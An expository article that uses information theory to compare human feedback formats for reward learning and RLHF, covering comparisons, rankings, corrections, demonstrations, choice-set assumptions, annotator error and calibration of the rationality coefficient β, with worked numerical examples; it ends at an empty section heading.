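# How much information different human feedback formats carry, and what training data they produce

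## Feedback formats and how their information is measured

Human feedback is one of the main sources of training data for AI systems. A person can approve a system's output, pick the better of two, rank several, correct a poor one or produce a good one from scratch. A learning algorithm uses many such responses to estimate what people want, then adjusts the system to match. Researchers developed much of the theory on robot arms and small simulated worlds. Developers of language models use the same kinds of response in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer.

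Writing a paragraph of feedback takes minutes, compared with a second for ticking a box. Information theory can quantify how much more information the learner gets from the paragraph, given some assumptions about how people respond.

### Five responses to one prompt

An annotation is one person's response to one request for feedback, and the feedback format is the kind of response requested. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. Someone asked whether the system knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL replied only with the name Jacob Zuma, who had left office years before. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, which was correct at the time, and added a long caution about checking recent sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Choosing the better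 of two outputs in this way is called a comparison, or pairwise preference.

The same person could have given feedback on the same prompt in four other ways. With binary feedback, the annotator sees a single answer, such as the Zuma one, and says yes or no to it. A ranking needs at least three answers, so here the annotator would also see a third, consisting only of the name Cyril Ramaphosa, and put all three in order from best to worst. For a correction, the annotator improves a flawed answer, here by replacing one name with the other. For a demonstration, the annotator sees only the prompt and writes a good answer from scratch.

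In *HelpSteer3* (2025), a dataset with more than 7,000 annotators, three to five people commented on each model response, and a separate group then edited the responses to follow the comments. The edits reflect the commenters' wishes as well as the editors'.

### Reward functions, beliefs and bits

In all five formats, the learner tries to infer the person's reward function, a rule that gives an output a higher score the more the person wants it. The learner starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the reward functions the person might have, and each annotation changes the probabilities.

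Suppose, as a greatly oversimplified example, that there are only two possible reward functions. One gives a point to every correct answer, whatever its length. The other gives a point to every short answer, right or wrong. If the learner assigns them equal probability, its uncertainty is one bit, the maximum for two possibilities.

Entropy extends the idea to any belief. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility and the sum runs over all of them. Four equally likely reward functions give two bits and eight give three, since doubling the number adds one bit. Entropy is lower when the probabilities are uneven. Two possibilities with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent give only 0.47 bits. Shannon (1948) introduced the measure in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which treated a message as a selection from a set of possible messages and ignored its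 meaning. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Shannon's work to experiments and scored each one by how much it adds to prior knowledge. Statisticians now call this Lindley's measure, and Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) describe it as widely used in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*.

An annotation is a small experiment on a person. Its expected information gain is the average reduction, in bits, of the learner's uncertainty about the reward function after one annotation. With θ for the unknown reward function and c for the annotator's response, it is

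I(θ;c) = H(c) − H(c|θ).

H(c) is the learner's uncertainty about what the annotator will answer. H(c|θ) is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the learner already knew the reward function, averaged over the learner's belief about that function. The difference is the uncertainty about the answer that comes from not knowing what the person wants. It equals H(θ) − H(θ|c), the fall in uncertainty about the reward function, and *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) lists this among several equivalent readings. The version with H(c) is often easier to use because there may be few possible answers, while there are usually infinitely many possible reward functions.

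Three comparisons illustrate the formula. In each, we assume the annotator always picks the higher-scoring answer and tosses a coin when the scores are equal.

- The bare "Jacob Zuma" against GPT-4's long and correct answer. The learner cannot predict the choice, so H(c) is one bit. Either reward function would fix the choice completely, so H(c|θ) is zero. The gain is one full bit, and the learner's question is settled.
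- GPT-4's answer against a rewording of the same length. The learner cannot predict this choice either, but the annotator is tossing a coin whichever reward function is the true one. One bit minus one bit leaves nothing.
- "Jacob Zuma" against "Cyril Ramaphosa". An annotator who wants correctness picks Ramaphosa, and one who wants brevity tosses a coin. H(c) is 0.81 bits, H(c|θ) is 0.5, and the gain is 0.31.

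The name includes the word "expected" because the gain can depend on which answer the annotator picks, as it does in the last case. A quarter of the time the annotator picks Zuma, which reveals the preference for brevity and gives the learner one bit. Otherwise the annotator picks Ramaphosa, which raises the probability of the correctness rule from a half to two thirds and gives the learner 0.08 bits. The average, weighted by how often each pick occurs, is 0.31 bits.

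In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) interpret the two terms as the robot's and the human's uncertainty about the answer. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person can give with confidence. For example, a robot learning how fast to move might ask whether its user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The question splits the range of speeds in half, but the user cannot tell the two speeds apart, so H(c|θ) is close to one bit and the answer carries almost no information.

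### Every response as a choice

None of this can start until the learner has a probability for each response under each reward function. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supplied a single recipe for many formats, and much later work builds on it. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice, and the recipe has two ingredients. The choice set, C, contains all the responses the annotator could have given, whether or not anyone displayed them. The grounding function, ψ, links each response to an output (or to a spread of outputs), because a reward function can score an output but has no score for a tick or a push on a robot's arm. The probability of a response is then proportional to exp(β × reward):

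P(c|θ) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where r is the reward under θ and the sum runs over every response c′ in the choice set. Given a response, the learner multiplies the old probability of each reward function by this number and rescales, which is ordinary Bayesian updating.

The rationality coefficient β represents how reliably the annotator picks higher-reward options. When β is zero, the annotator chooses at random. As β approaches infinity, the annotator never errs, and a response becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option scores at least as high as every other option in the set. If two answers differ by one point of reward, the annotator picks the better one 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 88 per cent when β is 2. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by assuming a person who settles for good enough, and whose choices on average fall a fixed amount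 short of the best. The exponential rule is the one that assumes nothing else about that person, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

A value of β means little by itself, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Values of β can therefore be compared only when the rewards share a scale. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard practice in language-model training is to fix β at a single value that represents the overall noisiness of the feedback.

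The choice sets for the five formats look like this.

| Format | Choice set | Link from response to output |
|---|---|---|
| Binary feedback | Yes and no | Yes stands for the output on display, no for the output the annotator had expected |
| Comparison | The two outputs on display | Each option stands for itself |
| Ranking | Every possible ordering of the outputs on display | Each ordering stands for a series of picks, best first |
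| Correction | Every change the annotator could have made | Each change stands for the output it would produce |
| Demonstration | Every output the annotator could have produced | Each option stands for itself |

Comparisons and demonstrations cause little argument. The other three rows hide some decisions.

Jeon and colleagues don't list rankings. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses the Plackett-Luce model for them, in which the annotator picks the best of the K outputs, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Each pick follows the exponential rule over the remaining outputs, and the probability of the whole ordering is the product of the picks' probabilities. Three outputs have six possible orderings, and five have 120.

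Researchers have not settled on one choice set for corrections. Jeon and colleagues consider a person who pushes a robot's arm off its course. The choice set is every push the person could have given, and the grounding function smoothly bends the rest of the planned path to fit. They also describe a variant called "improvement", which has only two options, the original output and the improved one. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, model all corrections as this kind of two-option choice. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) also compares the corrected behaviour with the behaviour it replaced, but adds comparisons among the robot's actions just before the person stepped in, because the timing of the intervention is also evidence.

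In the South African case, an annotator replaces "Jacob Zuma" with "Cyril Ramaphosa" and changes nothing else. On the two-way reading, this shows only that the annotator prefers the new answer to the old one. On the wide reading, it also shows that the annotator prefers the new answer to every other edit, including one that adds a caution about checking recent sources, which suggests that this person has little use for cautions. That conclusion is sound if the annotator considered adding a caution, but unsupported if the idea never occurred to them.

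Researchers agree on the choice set for binary feedback but not on its grounding. Jeon and colleagues link "no" to whatever output the annotator had expected, because experiments had found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. The learner may never see that expected output and has to guess it. In *INQUIRE*, a robot-learning system from 2022, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues take "yes" to mean that the output beats all the alternatives and "no" to mean that the alternatives beat it. This makes approving an output equivalent to demonstrating it, which seems to read far too much into approval, since people approve of many things they would not have produced themselves. In their own experiments, the simulated teacher said "yes" whenever an output reached a certain reward, which implies much less than the learner inferred.

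A choice set can include a threshold for acceptability. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets annotators who choose among several answers reject them all. An ordinary comparison records the better of two bad answers the same way as the better of two good ones. With the reject option, choosing an answer also shows that the annotator found it acceptable.

### When the choice set is a guess

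A comparison records the two outputs the annotator chose between, but a demonstration or correction doesn't record the options the person had. Jeon and colleagues call such an implicit set of options "risky" because the learner has to assume what they were, though it also benefits from the person's search through countless possibilities.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate the danger with a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Annotators are often in the same position. An annotator who writes "Cyril Ramaphosa" from memory, with no time to look anything up, could not have written a dated answer with a source. A learner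 that assumes this option was available will infer that the annotator dislikes sources. Even comparisons carry some of this risk, because people may not read a long answer to the end.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across small grids, where the true reward function penalised lava and wasted steps. Some mismatches between the person's real choice set and the one the learner assumed made the learner overconfident, and others made it underconfident. The worst results came when the person had only poor routes to choose from and the learner's assumed set left some of these out while including better ones. In one such case, the person picked the less bad of two routes through lava. That route was the longest in the learner's assumed set and crossed the most lava, so the learner wrongly inferred that the person wanted long routes and lava. This kind of mismatch reduced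 average reward by 2.06 relative to a learner with the right choice set, compared with 0.23 when the assumed set contained all the person's real options as well as the better ones.

They advise erring on the side of a large assumed choice set. As long as it includes everything the person could have done, the person's choice is unlikely to come out as the worst option in it. This is sensible for small grids but awkward elsewhere. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) object that the choice set for a demonstration is huge and possibly infinite, so the sum in the denominator is hard to work with when the reward function is complicated. They restrict the alternatives to outputs the learner has seen, and treat a demonstration as better than anything the system itself has produced. This claim is weaker but probably truer. The measured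 information in a demonstration or correction therefore depends on which choice set someone assumes, and the same text can carry many bits or few.

### Record size, information and effect on the model

The storage an annotation takes up differs from the information it carries about the reward function, which is H(c) − H(c|θ). GPT-4's answer about the president runs to about 200 characters, or 1,600 bits at eight bits per character, while a yes or no fits into one bit. If an annotator had written that answer as a demonstration, most of the 1,600 bits would encode spelling, grammar and the choice of one phrasing among many equally good ones. This variation raises both H(c) and H(c|θ), so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The learner's uncertainty also limits how much information an annotation can carry. If the learner is choosing between two reward functions, that uncertainty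 is at most one bit, and no annotation of any length can reduce it by more.

I(θ;c) measures information about the reward function, which differs from the effect on the trained model. Lindley proposed the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach decisions. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, notes that Bernardo justified it in terms of decisions in 1979, but that argument treats a better belief as the goal, while the goal of training is better outputs. If two reward functions disagree only about answers the model would never give, an annotation that tells them apart carries information but doesn't change the model's behaviour. Similarly, in the grid experiments of Freedman and colleagues, the learner's belief shifted in every class of mismatch, yet the median loss of reward was zero because the shift was usually too small to change which route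 was best.

The value of feedback also depends on which outputs it gives information about. *MAVRL* (2026) presents a method for learning from several feedback types together and maps what each type taught the learner in a grid world. Demonstrations determined the reward along the expert's path but left it uncertain across large regions. Comparisons gave information about more of the grid, but they sometimes led the learner to assign high reward to squares that the agent merely passed through often. The two formats could therefore provide the same number of bits but inform the learner about different places, only some of which the system will encounter in use.

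The standard pipeline for training language models, as Liu and colleagues describe it, starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations. It then uses comparisons to estimate the reward function, which guides further training. A demonstration can therefore change the model a great deal without anyone inferring a reward function from it, and I(θ;c) does not measure that change.

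## Calculating what one error-free annotation can tell

An error-free annotator always gives the response that their own reward function scores highest, as if β were infinite. Real annotators make mistakes, which changes the results, but the method is easier to follow without them. It has four steps.

1. List the reward functions the person might have, and give each one a probability.
2. List the responses in the choice set.
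3. For each reward function, work out which response the annotator would give.
4. For each response, add up the probabilities of the reward functions that lead to it. The entropy of these totals is the expected information gain.

Step 4 omits the second term of I(θ;c) = H(c) − H(c|θ). This is valid as long as each reward function leads to exactly one response, because H(c|θ) is then zero and the information gain equals H(c), the learner's uncertainty about the response.

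### Four answers in 24 possible orders

Suppose a language model has written four answers, A, B, C and D, to one prompt, and the annotator likes no two of them equally. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders from best to worst. An error-free annotator's choices among these answers depend only on their order, not on how far apart their scores are, so each order can stand for all the reward functions that produce it. If the learner assigns equal probability to the 24 orders, its uncertainty is log₂ 24, or 4.585 bits.

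Now the annotator compares A with B. A ranks above B in 12 of the 24 possible orders and below B in the other 12, so each outcome has a probability of one half. Either outcome leaves 12 possible orders and gives one bit of information.

With binary feedback on A, the gain depends on what the annotator means by "yes". If the annotator approves the better half of the answers, "yes" means that A is in the top two. That is true in 12 of the 24 orders, so the gain is again one bit. If the annotator approves only the best answer, "yes" has a probability of one quarter, because A comes first in 6 orders. A "yes" leaves those 6 orders and gives two bits, while a "no" is three times as likely but leaves 18 orders and gives only 0.415 bits. The average gain is therefore 0.811 bits.

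For a correction, the annotator starts from A. If a small edit can turn A into B or C but not D, the annotator returns the best of A, B and C, and the gain is log₂ 3. For a demonstration, the annotator produces the best of all four, and the gain is log₂ 4.

| Request | Possible responses | Gain in bits | Orders that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary feedback: is A the best? | 2 | 0.811 | 6 or 18 |
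| Binary feedback: is A in the top two? | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Comparison of A and B | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Correction of A, with B and C in reach | 3 | 1.585 | 8 |
| Demonstration of the best of the four | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Ranking of A, B and C | 6 | 2.585 | 4 |
| Ranking of all four | 24 | 4.585 | 1 |

Outside such tidy examples, researchers have to shorten the list of reward functions. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, reduced the possible rewards for coloured squares in a grid to 1,000 candidates, which limits the learner's uncertainty to 9.97 bits. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, draw M reward functions at random from the learner's current belief and estimate the gain as

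I ≈ (1/M) Σ_c Σ_θ P(c|θ) · log₂( M · P(c|θ) / Σ_θ′ P(c|θ′) ).

The 24 orders can serve as the sample. P(c|θ) is 1 if order θ implies response c and 0 otherwise. When the question is whether A is the best, 6 orders contribute log₂(24/6) each and 18 contribute log₂(24/18) each. The average is 0.811, as before. Unlike the shortcut in step 4, this formula also works for annotators who make mistakes.

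### Two ceilings on the gain

Entropy is never negative, and this puts two upper limits on the gain.

Since the gain is H(c) − H(c|θ), it cannot exceed H(c). With N possible responses, H(c) is at most log₂ N, which it reaches when they are all equally likely. A comparison therefore provides at most one bit, as Bıyık and colleagues note, and so does a yes or no, however long and detailed the outputs are. Picking the best of K outputs provides at most log₂ K bits, and ranking them provides at most log₂ K!, where K! is the number of possible orderings. With ten outputs, the maximum is 3.3 bits for picking the best and 21.8 for a full ranking.

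The gain is also H(θ) − H(θ|c), so it cannot exceed H(θ), the learner's remaining uncertainty. Suppose earlier annotations have made the learner 90 per cent sure that the order is A, B, C, D, with the other 10 per cent split equally among the 18 orders in which A is not the best. The learner's uncertainty is 0.886 bits, and even a full ranking can provide no more than that. Asking whether A is the best provides 0.469 bits. If the annotator unexpectedly says no, 18 equally likely orders remain and the learner's uncertainty rises to 4.17 bits. According to the review *Optimal experimental design*, the gain is never negative on average, although a single response can leave the learner less certain than before.

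The ceilings hold for every annotator, but the shortcut in step 4 fails when options tie, because the reward function no longer determines the response. Bıyık and colleagues found this flaw in volume removal, an established method for choosing questions that favours those whose possible answers all look equally likely. They proved that a question with identical options gets the highest possible score under this method, although the answer contains no information. Subtracting H(c|θ) reduces that question's score to zero.

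A format can also carry far less information than its maximum because the outputs shown to the annotator are poorly chosen. Larian and colleagues simulated routes through grids with lava, where touching lava mattered far more than anything else. Randomly chosen pairs of routes seldom differed in how much lava they touched, so many comparisons taught the learner little. Emergency stops, in which the person halts the robot partway, worked better in these grids because people tended to stop the robot just before it entered the lava.

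The list of reward functions matters as much as the list of responses. Suppose the learner also wants to know how many of the four answers the annotator finds acceptable, from none to all. With five possibilities for each order, the list grows to 120 entries and the uncertainty to 6.907 bits. A full ranking still provides 4.585 bits. Comparisons cannot reduce the remaining 2.322 bits because, as Liu and colleagues explain, they depend only on differences between rewards. Four good answers can produce the same comparisons as four bad ones. Once the learner knows the order, binary feedback on whether the second-best answer is acceptable provides 0.971 of the remaining bits.

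### A ranking as a series of choices

In the Plackett-Luce model, a ranking is a series of choices of the best remaining output. If a₁ is the first choice, a₂ the second and a_K the last, the probability of the ranking is

P(a₁, …, a_K | θ) = ∏ᵢ exp(β · r(aᵢ)) / Σ_{j≥i} exp(β · r(aⱼ)).

Each factor is the probability of one choice, and its denominator covers only the outputs that the annotator has not yet placed. Suppose A, B, C and D have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. The annotator puts A first with a probability of 0.644, then B ahead of C and D with 0.665, then C ahead of D with 0.731, which leaves D last. The probability of the correct ranking is the product of these three numbers, 31 per cent. It rises to 98 per cent at a β of 5 and approaches 100 per cent as β approaches infinity.

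The information in a ranking adds up in the same way. In the example with 24 orders, picking the best of four answers provides 2 bits, picking the best of the remaining three provides 1.585, and picking the better of the last two provides 1, for a total of 4.585 bits for the full ranking. A ranking therefore provides the information in a demonstration plus the order of the other answers.

Rankings can also reveal disagreement among annotators that single comparisons hide. Suppose half of the annotators prefer the order A, B, C, D and the other half prefer the reverse, and the learner does not know who gave which response. Every comparison then splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were guessing. With full rankings, only two of the 24 possible orders appear, so the learner can tell that there are two camps. Splitting the rankings into unconnected pairs would destroy this evidence. Myers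 and colleagues chose rankings for this reason, since they wanted to learn several reward functions at once from anonymous responses. They show that enough rankings of K outputs can generally identify up to ⌊(K−2)/2⌋! different reward functions, where the brackets mean rounding down. By this formula, rankings of six outputs are enough to tell two camps apart, though easy cases like the one above may need fewer.

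### Why later annotations provide less

After A beats B, 12 orders remain. If the annotator then compares B with C, the outcome is partly predictable because B has already lost once. B beats C in only 4 of the 12 orders, those that rank A above B and B above C. The two possible outcomes therefore have probabilities of one third and two thirds, and the comparison provides 0.918 bits instead of one.

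A second comparison between C and D still provides a full bit, because the first result has no bearing on either of them. Repeating the comparison of A with B provides no information. If B then beats C, comparing A with C provides none either, because A must win. Liu and colleagues make the same point about language models, that a comparison with a nearly certain outcome contributes little information.

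One way for a learner to put all four answers in order is to compare A with B, then C with D, then the two winners. Each of these comparisons provides one bit. If A wins twice and C beats D, three orders remain: ABCD, ACBD and ACDB. Comparing B with D then provides 0.918 bits. The order is settled if D wins, but if B wins, a fifth comparison has to decide between B and C. On average this takes 4.67 comparisons, slightly more than the 4.585 bits the learner needs. No plan could always finish in four, because four comparisons have only 16 possible sets of results and there are 24 orders.

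Other formats stop providing new information before the learner knows the whole order. An error-free annotator asked to demonstrate the best answer will demonstrate the same one every time, so repeated demonstrations provide two bits in total and never reveal the order of the other three. Questions about the top two provide at most 2.585 bits in total, because they identify the top pair but not which of the pair is better.

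Jeon and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulated grids, where the learner had to work out how much a person valued each of three colours. Demonstrations eliminated many candidate reward functions at the start but few after that, while comparisons were slower but eliminated more in the end.

Larian and colleagues measured how quickly the returns diminish in one small grid world with two kinds of square. A reward function in this world has one weight for each kind, so every candidate is a point on a disc. An error-free annotation removes the points that conflict with it, leaving a wedge. If all points start out equally likely, each halving of the area provides one bit of information. The researchers drew 1 to 20 random annotations of each format and repeated this 100 times.

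- One demonstration was enough to reduce the disc to a narrow wedge, and further demonstrations changed it little. A demonstrated route shows that the action taken in each square was at least as good as every alternative there, so it makes many cuts at once.
- Each comparison makes only one cut, but new pairs of routes can cut in new directions. After 15 to 20 comparisons, the wedge was almost as narrow as with demonstrations.
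- Corrections also make one cut each, and they left a wide wedge even after 20. The corrected route has to start in the same square as the original, so later corrections tended to cut in much the same directions as earlier ones.

A second demonstration could add little to the first because there were only two weights to learn. A more complex reward function would probably need more demonstrations.

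### Why a free-form demonstration may tell the learner little

If an annotator can write any 30 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, a demonstration can carry at most 399 bits. Almost all of that information could be unrelated to the reward function.

Much of a written answer's entropy comes from the choice among equally good wordings, which adds the same amount to H(c) and H(c|θ) and so cancels out of the gain. Suppose each of the answers A to D has 1,000 equally good wordings, and the annotator picks one of the best answer's wordings at random. H(c) rises to 11.97 bits and H(c|θ) to 9.97, so the gain is still two bits.

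*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as independent of any particular output, so the annotator may also write something unrelated to the outputs the learner needs to judge. Suppose there are 100 possible answers, every order of them is equally likely, and the model tends to give four of them, A to D. A demonstration of the best of the 100 provides 6.64 bits about the order of all 100. But 96 times out of 100 the annotator will write something other than A, B, C or D, which leaves all 24 orders of those four as likely as before. On average, the demonstration provides only 0.08 bits about the order of those four, while a single comparison between A and B would provide one bit. The demonstration gives the model an excellent answer to imitate, but it barely helps in judging the answers the model already gives.

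Demonstrations tend to be more informative in small simulated worlds. Ghosal and colleagues found that they provided more information than comparisons or emergency stops when the simulated person rarely made mistakes. A route through a grid doesn't have the many harmless variations in wording that a written answer has, and most of its steps give information about the rewards of nearby squares.

### How the size of an edit limits a correction

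A correction always provides information about an answer the model actually produced, but the annotator has fewer options than when writing a demonstration. An annotator who may replace one word in a 30-word answer, again from a vocabulary of 10,000, can make about 300,000 different corrections, so each carries at most 18.2 bits. Allowing two replacements raises the maximum to 35.3 bits. Only a complete rewrite has the same 399-bit maximum as a demonstration.

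The same happens on a smaller scale with the four answers. If the annotator can change A only to B, the correction provides one bit, the same as a comparison of the two. If C is also available, it provides 1.585 bits, and if D is too, it provides two bits, the same as the demonstration. These figures assume that the learner knows which answers were available. When the annotator changes A to B but could also have chosen C, a learner that infers only that B beats A is left with 12 of the 24 possible orders. If it also infers that B beats C, 8 orders remain, and it gains an extra 0.585 bits.

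In robotics, a correction usually covers only part of the task. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes corrections as covering just a few steps and demonstrations as almost always covering more, such as an entire attempt at the task. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. A person who demonstrates a route around the rug shows that the rug is worth avoiding and that the goal is worth reaching, because some of the routes they could have taken never get there. A person who pushes the robot off the rug partway shows only that the rug is worth avoiding, because every push they could have given would still have left the robot on a path to the goal.

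## Adjusting the calculation for annotator error

An annotator who makes mistakes can give different responses under the same reward function. H(c|θ) is then above zero, and the learner has to subtract it from H(c).

Suppose the annotator comparing A with B picks the worse answer 10 per cent of the time. The learner still assigns equal probability to both outcomes, so H(c) is still one bit. But knowing which answer is better would leave 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the annotator's choice, the entropy of a 90–10 split, so the comparison provides the remaining 0.531 bits. The same subtraction works for demonstrations of the best of the four answers.

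| Annotation | Uncertainty about the response | Part due to mistakes | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, always right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Comparison, right 90% of the time | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Demonstration, always the best answer | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Demonstration, best answer 70% of the time, each other answer 10% | 2 | 1.357 | 0.643 |
| Demonstration, best answer 40% of the time, each other answer 20% | 2 | 1.922 | 0.078 |

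Without errors, the demonstration provides twice as much information as the comparison. In the last row, the demonstration is right 40 per cent of the time, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but it provides only about a seventh as much information as a comparison that is right 90 per cent of the time.

Repeating a comparison is also worthwhile when annotators make mistakes. With a 10 per cent error rate, a second response adds 0.211 bits, provided the mistakes are independent. If the annotator misread answer A and never looks at it again, the second response will repeat the mistake and add nothing.

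### Comparisons can win even at the same β

The reversal in the table depends on the annotator comparing answers well but demonstrating them badly. If the four answers have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1 for both formats, a demonstration provides 0.633 bits, while a comparison of two randomly chosen answers provides only 0.358 bits.

Ghosal and colleagues found a reversal that occurs without such a difference in reliability. They simulated a grid of 10 by 10 squares in four colours, with a goal in the bottom-right corner. The reward function gave each colour a value, and the learner had to work out the four values. For each of three formats (demonstrations, comparisons of two routes, and emergency stops), they found the most informative request and calculated its expected information gain at different values of β. Comparisons provided the most information when β was low, and demonstrations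 when it was high.

They explain this with a toy model. The person cares about one of N directions, such as length, and wants either more or less of it, which gives 2N equally likely reward functions. Each direction has two extreme choices (a very long answer and a very short one) and 2K conservative choices, K leaning each way. In the direction the person cares about, an extreme choice earns R₁ if it goes the way they want and −R₁ if it goes the other way, while a conservative choice earns R₂ or −R₂. Every choice in the other directions earns R₃, where R₁ > R₂ > R₃ > 0. A person giving a demonstration can pick any choice, while a comparison offers only the two extremes of one direction.

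Take one direction, with β = 1, R₁ = 1, R₂ = 0.5 and K = 5.

- In the comparison, the person picks the extreme they want with a probability of e/(e + e⁻¹), or 0.881. The entropy of that split is 0.527 bits, so the gain is 0.473.
- In the demonstration, the person has 12 choices. Under the exponential rule, the two extremes have a combined weight of e + e⁻¹ = 3.09, and the ten conservative choices have a combined weight of 5(e^0.5 + e^−0.5) = 11.28. The person therefore picks an extreme 21.5 per cent of the time, which provides 0.473 bits as before. The rest of the time they pick a conservative choice. This leans the way they want with a probability of only 0.731, so it provides 0.160 bits. The average is 0.227.

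The comparison gives more information because it removes the ten conservative choices. A careless annotator is less likely to pick any one of these than the best extreme, but still picks from the ten most of the time, and those picks reveal little.

With four directions and a person who never errs, there are eight candidate reward functions. Each has a different best choice, so a demonstration identifies the right one and provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The comparison covers only one direction, which is the relevant one a quarter of the time. Otherwise both options earn R₃, and the person picks either with equal probability. H(c) is 1 bit and H(c|θ) is 0.75 bits, so the comparison provides 0.25 bits. Comparing extremes from two different directions is better, but still provides only 0.5 bits.

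Both effects apply when there are several directions and the person sometimes errs. With four directions, R₃ = 0.25 and the other values unchanged, the ranking of the formats changes as β rises.

| β | Comparison of one direction's extremes | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 bits | 0.057 bits |
| 3 | 0.244 bits | 0.423 bits |
| No errors | 0.25 bits | 3 bits |

A comparison can beat a demonstration at the same β only if the learner can find a pair of options that it expects to be far apart. The learner cannot do this in the example with four answers, because every order is equally likely and the expected gap is therefore the same for every pair.

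### Why overestimating β is worse than underestimating it

All these figures assume the learner uses the annotator's true error rate. If it uses the wrong rate, the information gain it calculates differs from the real gain. One way to measure the real gain is the average increase in log₂ of the probability that the learner assigns to the true reward function. This average equals the expected information gain when the learner's assumptions are right, but it can be negative when they are wrong. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes a measure for the same purpose, which counts information gained or lost relative to the true model.

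Here is the comparison of A with B again, with an annotator who is in fact wrong 10 per cent of the time.

| Error rate the learner assumes | Calculated gain in bits | Real gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.119 | 0.363 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 1% | 0.919 | 0.323 |
| 0.1% | 0.989 | 0.002 |

A learner that overestimates the annotator's error rate learns more slowly than it could, but its belief still moves towards the truth on average. Underestimating the error rate makes the expected information gain high, but below an assumed error rate of about 0.1 per cent the learner's belief gets worse on average, because it treats the annotator's rare mistakes as near-proof of the wrong order.

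Ghosal and colleagues saw the same asymmetry in their grid. They simulated people with different values of β, gave the learner five annotations, and measured how much reward it lost by acting on what it had inferred. A learner that always assumed a β of 1 did much worse than one with the right β when the person was less reliable than a β of 1 implies, but about as well when the person was more reliable. Underestimating β made the inferred values of the colours less accurate, but usually didn't change the best route.

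Part of their explanation is a proof that when the person picks an option worth one point less than the best, the probability of that pick under the true reward function falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. In a comparison between two options, that probability is 27 per cent when β is 1 and 0.7 per cent when β is 5, so the same mistake counts far more heavily against the true reward function at the higher β.

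They also argue, too strongly, that when the person never errs, the true reward function is always among those that fit best, whatever β the learner assumes. If the true reward function puts A one point ahead of B and the person picks A, a reward function that puts A ten points ahead fits the choice better at any positive, finite β. The simulations and arithmetic like that in the table better support their advice to choose a β that is too low rather than too high.

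### Estimating β from a known reward

To avoid guessing β, Ghosal and colleagues calibrate it. They tell the person which reward function to pursue, collect some annotations, and pick the β that makes those annotations most probable. This means maximising the sum, over the calibration annotations, of

β · r(c) − ln Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where r is the known reward and the inner sum runs over the choice set. For comparisons between options one point apart, the solution is simple. Someone who picks the better option 90 per cent of the time has a β of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. In simulation, five annotations for each of four known reward functions were enough to estimate β to within about 0.05 on average.

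A wrong β can do harm in two ways, because the learner uses β both to choose a format and to interpret the response. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, but the learner assumed 1 for all three. Most of the harm came from choosing the wrong format, because the learner undervalued comparisons. When the learner assumed 10 for every format but the true values were all 1 or lower, misinterpreting the responses did more harm than choosing the wrong format. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the common rule of collecting demonstrations first and comparisons later is no substitute for calibrating β.

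They then tried calibration on seven people, aged 21 to 58, in the same kind of grid. The screen showed each person five reward functions, and the person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard. The marker moved six times a second and kept going in its last direction if the person didn't press a key in time. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see both routes, with a count of the steps on each colour. The learner estimated β from four of the reward functions and then had to infer the fifth.

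Calibrating β instead of assuming it was 1 reduced the loss of reward when the learner used demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when it could choose between the formats (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

The study shows that calibration helps when formats differ in difficulty. It cannot show that demonstrations are usually the harder format, because the researchers designed the task to make them harder. The 35 trials also came from only seven people, who all gave their demonstrations before their comparisons. These people were pursuing an assigned reward function, and they might be more consistent, or less, when pursuing their own wishes. Ghosal and colleagues accept that estimating β without an assigned reward function remains an open problem.

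### Mistakes that all point the same way

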